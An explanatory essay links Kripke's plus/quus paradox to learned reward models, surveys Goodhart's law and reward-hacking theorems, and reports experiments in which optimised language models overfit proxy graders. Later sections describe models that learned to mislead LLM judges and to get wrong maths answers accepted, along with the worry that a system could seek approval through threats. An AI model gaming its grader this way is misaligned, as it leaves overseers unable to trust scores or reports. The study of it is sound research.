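# Optimisation pressure as an adversarial search for deviant readings of a reward

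## What is a deviant reading of a reward, and what does an optimiser have to do with it?

In machine learning, a reward is a number attached to something a system does, and training adjusts the system to do more of what gets high numbers. Programmers can write some rewards down directly, such as the score in a game. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness or good style, so developers fit a reward to examples of human judgement. The examples are finite, and many reward functions agree with all of them but differ on cases nobody judged. The intended reading is the function the designers meant, if there is one, including its values on cases nobody has considered. A deviant reading is a function that agrees with the intended reading on all the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

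In 1982, the American philosopher Saul Kripke set out a closely related argument that a speaker's past use of a word fits many rules, and that no fact about the speaker settles which one the speaker meant. The argument only requires deviant rules to be possible. Developers, however, build a reward in order to optimise against it. An optimiser is any process that selects outputs, or policies for producing outputs, because they score highly. This selection can lead a system to cases where the readings differ.

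### How developers learn a reward from comparisons

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a function that scores any output. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages in finishing a language model. Developers also train on tasks where a program can check the answer, and they use RLHF mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

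A typical record in preference data holds a prompt, a response that an annotator preferred and one that they rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such records as ground truth. Annotators judge under instructions and time pressure, reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which links the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

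P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number.

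Since only differences enter the formula, the data don't fully determine the scores. Developers could add any constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt without changing the fit or which response scores highest. The ambiguity is more serious for responses unlike any that people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes the inferred reward for such responses as underdetermined, though the reward model still returns a number for every string. Lambert calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective", meaning a measure that developers optimise in place of what they want.

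### Plus and quus

Kripke published his argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. He offered it as Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and allowed that Wittgenstein might not have approved of every formulation. The example concerns the plus sign. Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57 and now meets the sum 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the right answer is 5, because in the past she used "+" for a different function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

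- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 sum to 125 but disputes that the speaker meant summing. Every calculation she has done fits quus as well as plus, and her past instructions to herself did not mention this one. "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples", Kripke writes, in a passage that Sider reproduces for students in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*. Most people have added numbers larger than 57, but the sceptic can move the threshold beyond the largest sum that the speaker has done.

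She might answer that she learned a rule, not a list of sums. The rule was to count out one heap, count out another, then count the two together. The lecture notes *Kripkenstein* (2009) give the sceptic's response, which is that the rule is made of more words, and "count" also has a deviant reading, "quount", that matches counting in every past case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists other candidates for what fixes her meaning that Kripke examines and rejects, including the speaker's dispositions, the simplicity of the addition hypothesis, a distinctive inner experience and an irreducible state of meaning addition. Philosophers have since defended several of these, and others have appealed to the community, the outside world or the naturalness of some properties.

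The puzzle is whether there is any fact about what the woman meant, not whether she can know it. The sceptic grants her a perfect memory, faultless arithmetic and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024) quotes Kripke's remark that "not even what an omniscient God would know" could establish whether she meant plus or quus. If complete information leaves the matter open, there is no fact for her to miss. Hannah Ginsborg, a philosopher who reads Kripke differently, thinks his argument does depend on a step about knowledge, much like Descartes's doubt about whether he is dreaming. Even on her reading, though, the conclusion is that the speaker means nothing by the sign, not that the speaker can't find out what she means.

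Kripke sets two conditions on an answer to the sceptic. First, the proposed fact must pick out addition and exclude quaddition, so it must fix the right answer in infinitely many cases, including 110 for 55 + 55 and 125 for 68 + 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensionality condition and reports that most philosophers accept it. Second, the fact must show why the speaker ought to answer 125 for 68 + 57. A fact that only predicted her answer would leave it arbitrary. Philosophers agree much less about this second condition. Some take it to mean that meanings impose obligations on speakers, others that speakers must be able to justify what they say, and a fair number deny that meaning involves any obligation.

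Nelson Goodman had earlier devised a case similar to Kripke's, but about which prediction the evidence supports rather than which rule somebody meant. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) defines an object as "grue" if it is green and has been observed before now, or if it is blue and has not. A thousand observed green emeralds are therefore also grue, and they seem to support the prediction that the next emerald will be blue as strongly as the prediction that it will be green.

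A few researchers have begun to bring Kripke into machine learning. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises Kripke's point about finite records of use and the appeal to public practice that he found in Wittgenstein.

 

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) extends the parallel to training data, which correspond to finite past use, so success on any finite set of tests does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. In the paper's own example of addition, models were almost perfect on sums of the lengths covered in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier work delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

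Barman and colleagues put the model in the place of Kripke's speaker. With a reward, the people behind the reward model fit that place better. Once training ends, the reward model's parameters fix a score for every string, so Kripke's question is about the standard by which some of those scores count as mistakes. The annotators judged certain pairs, and the designers had something in mind when they asked for the more helpful answer. A sceptic can ask what made them mean one extension of their judgements and not another. Barman and colleagues do not consider an optimiser that selects for high scores. That step comes from combining their parallel with the research on reward models.

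### Two readings that agree on eleven cases

A small example shows what the optimiser adds. Let the training cases be the whole numbers from 0 to 10. Reading A gives every number x the score x. Reading B gives the score x to numbers up to 10 and the score 20 − x to numbers above 10.

| Case x | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 9 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
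| 100 | 100 | −80 |

For a more concrete example, let x be the number of details in an answer. Under both readings, each of the first ten details improves the answer. Each detail after the tenth improves it under reading A but makes it worse under reading B.

Readings A and B agree on all eleven training cases, and comparisons distinguish them no better than scores do. The eleven cases make 55 pairs, and A and B give the same difference in score for each pair, so the Bradley–Terry formula assigns the same probability to every judgement an annotator could make. A million more labels on the numbers from 0 to 10 would not distinguish the two readings, and neither would a test set from the same range.

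An optimiser that maximises A over the numbers from 0 to 100 picks 100, where B gives −80. How much this matters depends on the range it can search. If the range were 0 to 12, it would pick 12, where B gives 8, not far below B's best score of 10. Beyond 10, the gap between the readings is 2x − 20, so it keeps widening as x increases.

Whether A or B is the deviant reading depends on which one the designers meant. Learning the wrong reading loses 90 points either way, but only one of the two mistakes takes the system to a case that nobody has judged. If the designers meant A and the reward model learned B, the optimiser stops at 10, a case that people have judged, and misses the 90 extra points that A offers at 100. If they meant B and the reward model learned A, the optimiser goes to the unjudged case at 100 and lands 90 points below B's maximum.

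*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example. Its reward is 0.6 times an output's true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score. One initially rare output has low acceptability, but its spurious score is high enough to give it the largest reward. Reward and acceptability still rise together over the base distribution, which is the spread of outputs the system produces before optimisation. Optimisation then multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward and a smaller λ means stronger pressure, and this shifts probability to the rare output. The reward in this example was already imperfect on familiar outputs, whereas A and B agree perfectly on theirs and the optimiser still finds outputs where they differ.

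### The argument in four steps

The example is an instance of a general argument:

1. A finite set of training data fits many readings of the reward.
2. Any two of these readings differ on some case outside the data.
3. An optimiser selects cases by their score and not by their familiarity.
4. So an optimiser whose range extends beyond the data can reach cases on which the readings differ.

The second step follows from logic alone, since two different functions that agree on the data must disagree somewhere else. The first does too, if every mathematical function counts as a candidate. An engineer may object that training is more likely to produce some functions than others, and that a network's design and earlier training could make nearly all deviant readings irrelevant in practice.

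Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provide evidence on that objection. They pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which controls the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were nearly equal in accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data. In a summarisation task, the largest ones matched the human preference 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several outputs and the others to score its pick. Reward models from a different pretraining run scored the pick significantly lower. Two reward models from different runs chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, in both summarisation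 and dialogue. The gap did not disappear as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

Equal accuracy is a weaker relation than the one between A and B, because two models can each be right 71 per cent of the time and err on different pairs. The experiment therefore does not show deviant readings in the strict sense. But it is evidence against the engineer's hope that ordinary training narrows the candidates to one, since changing the seed was enough to produce reward models that diverge under selection.

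The third step describes optimisation by score alone. In practice, developers often also favour familiar outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grew with the KL divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Reinforcement learning still lowered the agreement between their reward models, especially when the penalty was weak. A statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes more generally that accuracy on existing labels is not enough, because the optimised system produces a different distribution of outputs from the one that was labelled.

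The word "can" matters in the conclusion because the result depends on the optimiser. An optimiser that maximises B stays at 10. One that only reweights outputs, as in the example with the spurious score, never reaches an output whose starting probability is zero. This offers little protection with language models, which give almost any string some probability, however small. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing systems into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. Researchers class such failures under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target.

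Kripke's sceptical argument requires only that plus and quus could differ in some case. It would go through even if nobody ever added 68 and 57. Someone who meant quus could add only small numbers all her life and never give a surprising answer. An optimiser turns such possible cases into actual outputs, and it favours the unfamiliar ones to which the reward model happens to give high scores.

A reply to the sceptic, who claims that no fact fixes what a speaker meant, has to settle more cases when a reward is heavily optimised. The sceptic's claim is no stronger than before, since its truth does not depend on anyone running an optimiser. For conversation, it may be enough to settle the familiar cases, because remote ones hardly ever come up. A reward under heavy optimisation needs a settled verdict on the remote cases too. If some fact makes B the reading that the designers meant, the choice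 of 100 is a mistake that engineers can try to detect in time. If no fact favours either reading, 100 is neither a mistake nor a success, and better measurement of the designers' intention will not help, because there is no fact about which reading they meant.

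## How does optimisation find the cases where two readings differ?

An optimiser looks for the case with the highest learned score. It has no access to the intended reading, so it can't search directly for the case where the two readings' scores differ most, as someone trying to expose the difference would. It can still arrive at a case where the scores differ widely, and a little algebra shows when.

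### An adversary and a maximiser

Write L(x) for the reward model's score for case x, I(x) for the score of x under the intended reading, and e(x) for the error, which is the gap between the two:

L(x) = I(x) + e(x)

An adversary maximises the size of e. A reward maximiser maximises the whole sum. Call the maximiser's choice m, and call the best case under the intended reading b. No case has a higher learned score than m, so L(m) is at least as high as L(b). Writing each side as a sum and rearranging gives:

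e(m) − e(b) ≥ I(b) − I(m) ≥ 0

The middle term is the intended quality that the maximiser gives up. This loss is at most the error at the maximiser's choice minus the error at the best case, so it is zero unless the first error is larger.

Readings A and B differ most at 100, where the gap is 180 points, so an adversary picks 100 whichever reading the designers meant. A maximiser also picks 100 if the reward model has learned A by mistake, because the error there is then +180. If the model has learned B by mistake, the error at 100 is −180, and the maximiser stays at 10, where the readings agree.

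A maximiser also passes over some upward errors. Suppose a gibberish answer has an intended score of −50 and an error of +40, while a good answer has an intended score of 8 and no error. An adversary looking for the largest error picks the gibberish, but a maximiser picks the good answer because its total score is 8 and the gibberish's is only −10. The two searches coincide only among candidates with equal intended scores, where only the error varies. They may therefore become more similar late in optimisation, when a system's outputs are already about as good as it can make them and further gains in score have to come from error.

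Kripke's sceptic is closer to the adversary, but a reward maximiser is more selective. The sceptic can use any sum for which plus and quus give different answers, whatever those answers are. A deviant reading that only lowers the scores of unfamiliar cases will not lead a reward maximiser to them.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. They imagine a regulator who has a goal G but can act only on a proxy M. The regulator accepts every state of the world in which M reaches some threshold, and raising that threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

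The regressional effect requires only random error. If the measure M is the goal G plus noise, cases with a very high M tend to have high noise as well as a high G. When G and the noise follow the same bell curve around zero, a case with an M of 4 has an expected G of only 2. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

The extremal effect occurs when high values of the proxy lie in circumstances unlike those in which people observed its relation to the goal. Sometimes the proxy is too simple, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve but departs from it further out. In other cases the relation changes at a boundary, as when wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer.

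The causal effect comes from intervening on the measure. Grades track learning until a teacher alters them, which leaves the learning unchanged. The adversarial effect requires another agent with different goals. In the usual story, the British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Extremal failure at a boundary has the same form as readings A and B, which agree up to 10 and differ above it. Quus also has this form, with its boundary at 57. A proxy that is too simple resembles the sceptic's example too if it matches the goal at every observed point, though Manheim and Garrabrant require only an approximate match. Regressional failure does not, because noise makes the proxy differ from the goal even in familiar cases, whereas plus and quus agree on every sum the speaker has done.

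Causal failure can separate two readings in another way. "Good answers" and "answers recorded as good" cover the same cases until a system interferes with the record. Adversarial failure works through one of the other three effects, so it adds an agent who exploits a divergence but no new kind of divergence. Manheim and Garrabrant do not make the comparison with Kripke themselves. Their G has a value in every state from the outset, and the sceptic disputes this for states that nobody has considered.

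### Why the tails of the error matter

Selection does more harm when very large errors are more common. Suppose that a case needs a score of 6, and that goal and error are independent. The case can reach 6 with 3 points from each or with 6 points from error alone. If both follow the standard bell curve, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely as the pure error. If both instead have a density proportional to e^(−√|x|), which falls off far more slowly, the pure error is about 2.8 times as likely as the even split. Statisticians call the bell curve light-tailed and the slower curve heavy-tailed. A very high score is usually evidence of some real quality when the tails are light, but it may be evidence of little except a very large error when they are heavy.

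*On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves several results of this kind for a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. It keeps only the cases with the highest measurements and examines how the goal and the measure relate among them.

| Goal | Error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The correlation shrinks towards zero very slowly, and the goal keeps rising |
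| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Beyond some point the correlation is zero, and the goal stops rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy-tailed) | The correlation turns negative, and the goal falls |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it "weak Goodhart" when further optimisation is useless and "strong Goodhart" when it does harm. In the heavy-tailed case, even a high overall correlation offers little protection. By their rough rule, a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 can become counterproductive once selection is stricter than the top 49 per cent. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

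If the error is independent of the goal, a case with a higher goal value is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a case with a lower one. Further selection can then undo earlier gains, but it cannot push the average goal value below where it started. Deviant readings don't satisfy this condition. When the designers mean B and the reward model learns A, the error grows exactly as the intended score falls. A number picked at random from 0 to 100 has an average B score of about −31, and the number that maximises A has a B score of −80, so optimising A is worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case without independence in which the expected goal value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Developers would therefore need to know where a reward model's large errors occur, as well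 as the average size of its errors.

### When two rewards can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, leave the size of the error aside and ask when improving a policy by one reward could make it worse by another. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value under a reward is the total that it can expect to earn, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two rewards are hackable if some pair of available policies has opposite rankings under them:

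J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the values under the two rewards, and π and π′ are the policies.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other two rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen under the proxy, but lower under the true reward. If the proxy omits only the kitchen, the two rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

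The second proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic and bedroom with 90 per cent probability, and otherwise cleans nothing, earns an average of 1.8 points under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the attic and kitchen earns 1 point under the proxy and 2 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to sets of policies that contain an open set. Roughly, such a set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward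 corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless two rewards point in the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises one value and lowers the other, and an open set contains policies with the changed frequencies. The result also applies to the sets of nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, since those contain open sets too.

Harmless proxies can exist when there are finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues originally claimed that every reward has a harmless proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the reward, as long as at least two of the policies differ in how often they take the various actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this claim.

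This 2026 paper adds the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. This rules out cases such as a set of two policies, where a reward can only rank the first higher, rank the second higher or tie them. A reward that ties them is constant, so any reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the original must reverse the ranking, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. The paper describes the missing condition as a minor error and re-derives the main theorem by a different method.

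The main theorem means that agreement on the training data does not by itself protect against deviant readings. If two readings rank even one pair of policies differently, and neither is constant, then a rich enough set of policies contains a conflict. An optimiser may not find that conflict, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is also symmetric, so it counts a policy that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. They remark that a system is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. By the same symmetry, readings A and B are hackable whichever one the reward model learns.

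*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical but strict, and applies it only to an optimised policy and a reference policy. A related theorem in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that any misspecification, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy. The paper calls the proxy in its proof "not particularly natural" and predicts that the most natural proxies will do well under a strong enough condition on the proxy. Both impossibility results show what the formal conditions permit, but neither gives the probability that training produces a harmful reading.

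### When leaving something out makes things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) comes closer to predicting harm. It studies proxies that omit part of what people value. It describes the world as a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy rises with some attributes and omits the rest. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because if one were any higher, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

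That may or may not be bad overall. Their main theorem therefore adds a condition, compactness, which requires that for every level of utility u, the set of states that the resource limit allows and that have utility of at least u is closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or has utility below u. Compactness holds if and only if, for every u, every such proxy and every attribute it ignores, optimisation eventually brings utility to u or below, provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough.

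The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), tests this theorem on a small example. People care about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and true utility is x + y. A state is affordable if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The proxy is x alone. Suppose that the world starts at (3, 3). One possible route to the proxy's maximum is this:

| x | y | Cost | True utility |
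|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first the optimiser uses spare resources, and both measures rise. After that, it can increase happiness only by giving up beauty, and each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. Giving up the last whole unit adds 0.08 units of happiness. The best state the resources allow is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64.

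The example also contains a deviant reading in the strict sense. If annotators only compared states with equal beauty, x and x + y would give the same difference in score for every pair, so the comparisons would fit both equally well. Neth does not make this connection, but it shows how an omission can be undetectable in the data and still determine where optimisation ends.

Neth first objects that compactness is too weak to explain harm. It holds in the example, yet a world that starts at (2, 2) also ends with a utility of 4.25, up from 4. The theorem guarantees harm only if the minimum for beauty is low enough, which it is not here. He also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Squeezing x + y into the range between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and optimising the proxy still moves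 the world into a corner, but compactness now fails.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some ignored feature is above its minimum, so maximising the proxy never reaches the true optimum. Actual Balance requires that some ignored feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves the world worse off than it was. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), where the utility of 6 is higher than anything achievable without beauty, but fails from (2, 2).

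The new conditions also assume less about value. Compactness depends on numerical utilities, while Actual Balance depends only on a ranking from better to worse, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. Neth's argument is therefore harder to reject for someone sceptical of precise utilities. A sceptic about meaning could still reject it, because Actual Balance depends on how we rank worlds where some valued feature is at its minimum, and few people have judged such worlds. Neth's results also cover only the long-run outcome of optimisation, not how soon the decline begins.

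### Does a trained system search against its reward?

All of this assumes that something is searching for high scores. Neth notes that modelling AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial and sets the debate aside. Picking the best of many samples is plainly a search, since the reward model scores every candidate and the one with the highest score is selected. Reinforcement learning is a less clear case, because the finished language model usually answers users without using the reward model.

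Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made this objection in a series of essays in 2022. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations in a network led to it, and that the network need not come to want reward. He also argued against designing agents to seek high scores from a grader, a component that evaluates their plans. Such an agent has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates, while an agent that wants diamonds does not, because a plan that only earns a high score from a diamond-grader produces no diamonds.

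One reply to Turner's objection is that training is a search even if the trained system does not search. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever motives the network has. But training can only reinforce outputs that the system produces, so it can't reinforce a flattering falsehood that the system never tries. The objection therefore affects how far the search extends and whether it continues after training, but not whether training selects for high-scoring outputs.

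Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, gives a reason to expect the search to go further. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes a system with two learning processes. One improves its picture of the world, and the other adjusts its desires to predict reward more accurately. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes, a problem Byrnes calls over-sculpting. If human approval is part of the reward, a capable system could learn to want approval it gets by threats.

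One possible remedy is to stop adjusting the desires at some point, or to adjust them only in some situations. A system might do this itself, as a person avoids cigarettes so as not to start wanting them. Byrnes cites one of Turner's essays as a hopeful version of this idea, in which a system with good early motives protects them from later training. But Byrnes doubts that stopping early is enough, because the system may learn the wrong desire first. "Don't get caught being misleading" is no harder to learn than "don't be misleading", and it is more directly connected to how people react.

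Stopping also causes a problem, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting. Which desires the system keeps may depend on accidents of training, and, more seriously, its concepts may not extend to new situations as people would want. Suppose the system values human flourishing and encounters a case that fits some associations of the phrase but not others. A person would consult their own reactions and think further. Byrnes expects the system to lack those reactions, so it might extend the concept almost at random. Byrnes is concerned with what the system will do and Kripke with whether any extension is correct, but either way, stopping the search for high scores does not settle what a concept covers beyond the familiar cases.

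A commenter on the essay replies that current language models already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using their training text and later training in a set of principles. The commenter also thinks that much of human morality comes from culture rather than instinct, citing the centuries in which people lived beside slaves without objecting. If so, a system that learns from human writing could acquire much of what people use to extend their concepts. Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a model's good judgement about a strange science-fiction scenario is weak evidence because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. This makes the disagreement hard to settle by testing, since any scenario that people have already described and judged is already somewhat familiar.

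## How far does a reward model hold up as optimisation increases?

Overoptimisation begins when further gains in a reward model's score lower the quality that developers wanted it to measure. To find that point, researchers need a reliable score for highly optimised outputs, including ones unlike anything people have judged. Human ratings are expensive, and detecting small effects requires many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model instead of human raters.

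This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and the experiment treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

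### Best-of-n sampling and the fitted curves

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model as it is:

1. The language model writes n answers to a prompt.
2. The proxy scores all n answers.
3. The system returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

A larger n means more optimisation pressure. The KL divergence between the returned answers and the model's ordinary ones has a simple formula:

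KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula above, let u be the share of ordinary answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, values near 1 are more likely, and the density is n·u^(n−1). The formula is the average logarithm of that density. With natural logarithms, it gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

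The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a proof that the formula is an upper bound in general. The true divergence can be below this bound. If a model always writes the same answer, for example, the best of 1,000 answers is that same answer, so the true divergence is zero.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

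- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gain and β measures how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It would return to its starting level at the best of about 24 million.

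Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up for longer. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

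Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. A small, well-aimed change to a model can alter its behaviour a lot, and a large one can leave both scores unchanged.

Random error alone would not explain the fall, since the gold score keeps rising when it and the error both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect. They give the example of a proxy that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. If the designers meant reading B, reading A is wrong about details in the same way.

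### What the gold model stipulates

The gold model gives a score to every string, including strings nobody has thought about, and the experiment treats that score as correct. The experiment therefore stipulates a standard that already covers every new case, which Kripke's sceptic says no speaker has. Any gap between proxy and gold is then an error by construction. The design can measure how far a proxy departs from a known target, but it cannot show that the target is indeterminate.

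Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further gap, between the labels and what people intend, which their experiment leaves out. One of their sample prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows this gap on a small scale. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, although its proxy score was much higher. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The pothole is therefore a better answer than the sponge by the experiment's standard, even though the sponge is the usual answer to the riddle.

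### When the grader is a language model

Developers now also use language models as graders, some of which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether more accurate graders of this kind train better writers. Their gold model, which had 32 billion parameters and had learned from Reddit votes on short stories, agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. Smaller graders, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the gold model's labels. Only some of these smaller graders reasoned before answering.

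The reasoning graders were more accurate at every size. The researchers then used both kinds of grader for online direct preference optimisation, in which a language model writes two stories, the grader picks one, and the model is updated to make the preferred story more likely relative to the other. In seven of eight matched settings, the graders that answered immediately produced writers with a higher peak gold rating. Those writers also lost less after the peak, 60 rating points on average against 130. Training a reasoning grader for longer could make it a worse reward. A version with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

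Accuracy on familiar pairs was a poor predictor of how well a grader held up under optimisation. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning was to blame, because the two kinds of grader were also trained differently. It is also unclear whether the higher-rated stories were better. A different language model preferred them in only 42 of 80 comparisons, and in one setting 94 per cent of them began with the same line.

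Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a different result on reasoning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model. With graders that did not reason, they saw the familiar pattern in which proxy scores rise and gold scores eventually fall. But the gold judge gave very high scores to language models trained with reasoning graders. The results may differ because these reasoning graders had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, which Liu and colleagues found to be essential, while those of Raychev and colleagues had learned only from verdicts.

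But when Liu and colleagues read the highly scored outputs, they found that the language models had learned a pattern of response that misled the gold judge. The same pattern also misled another judge, GPT-4.1. On a public creative-writing test, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. These outputs succeeded by the gold judge's standard, so Liu and colleagues must be applying a different standard when they call them adversarial. A plot of proxy and gold scores would have shown no overoptimisation.

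In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured results against a firmer standard, the correct answers to school mathematics problems. Wang trained two small language models on the verdicts of judges that saw each solution but not the answer key. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The results below are for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, on 200 held-out problems.

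| Source of reward | Correct answers, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepted, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 judge, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| The answer key | 33% → 32% | no judge |

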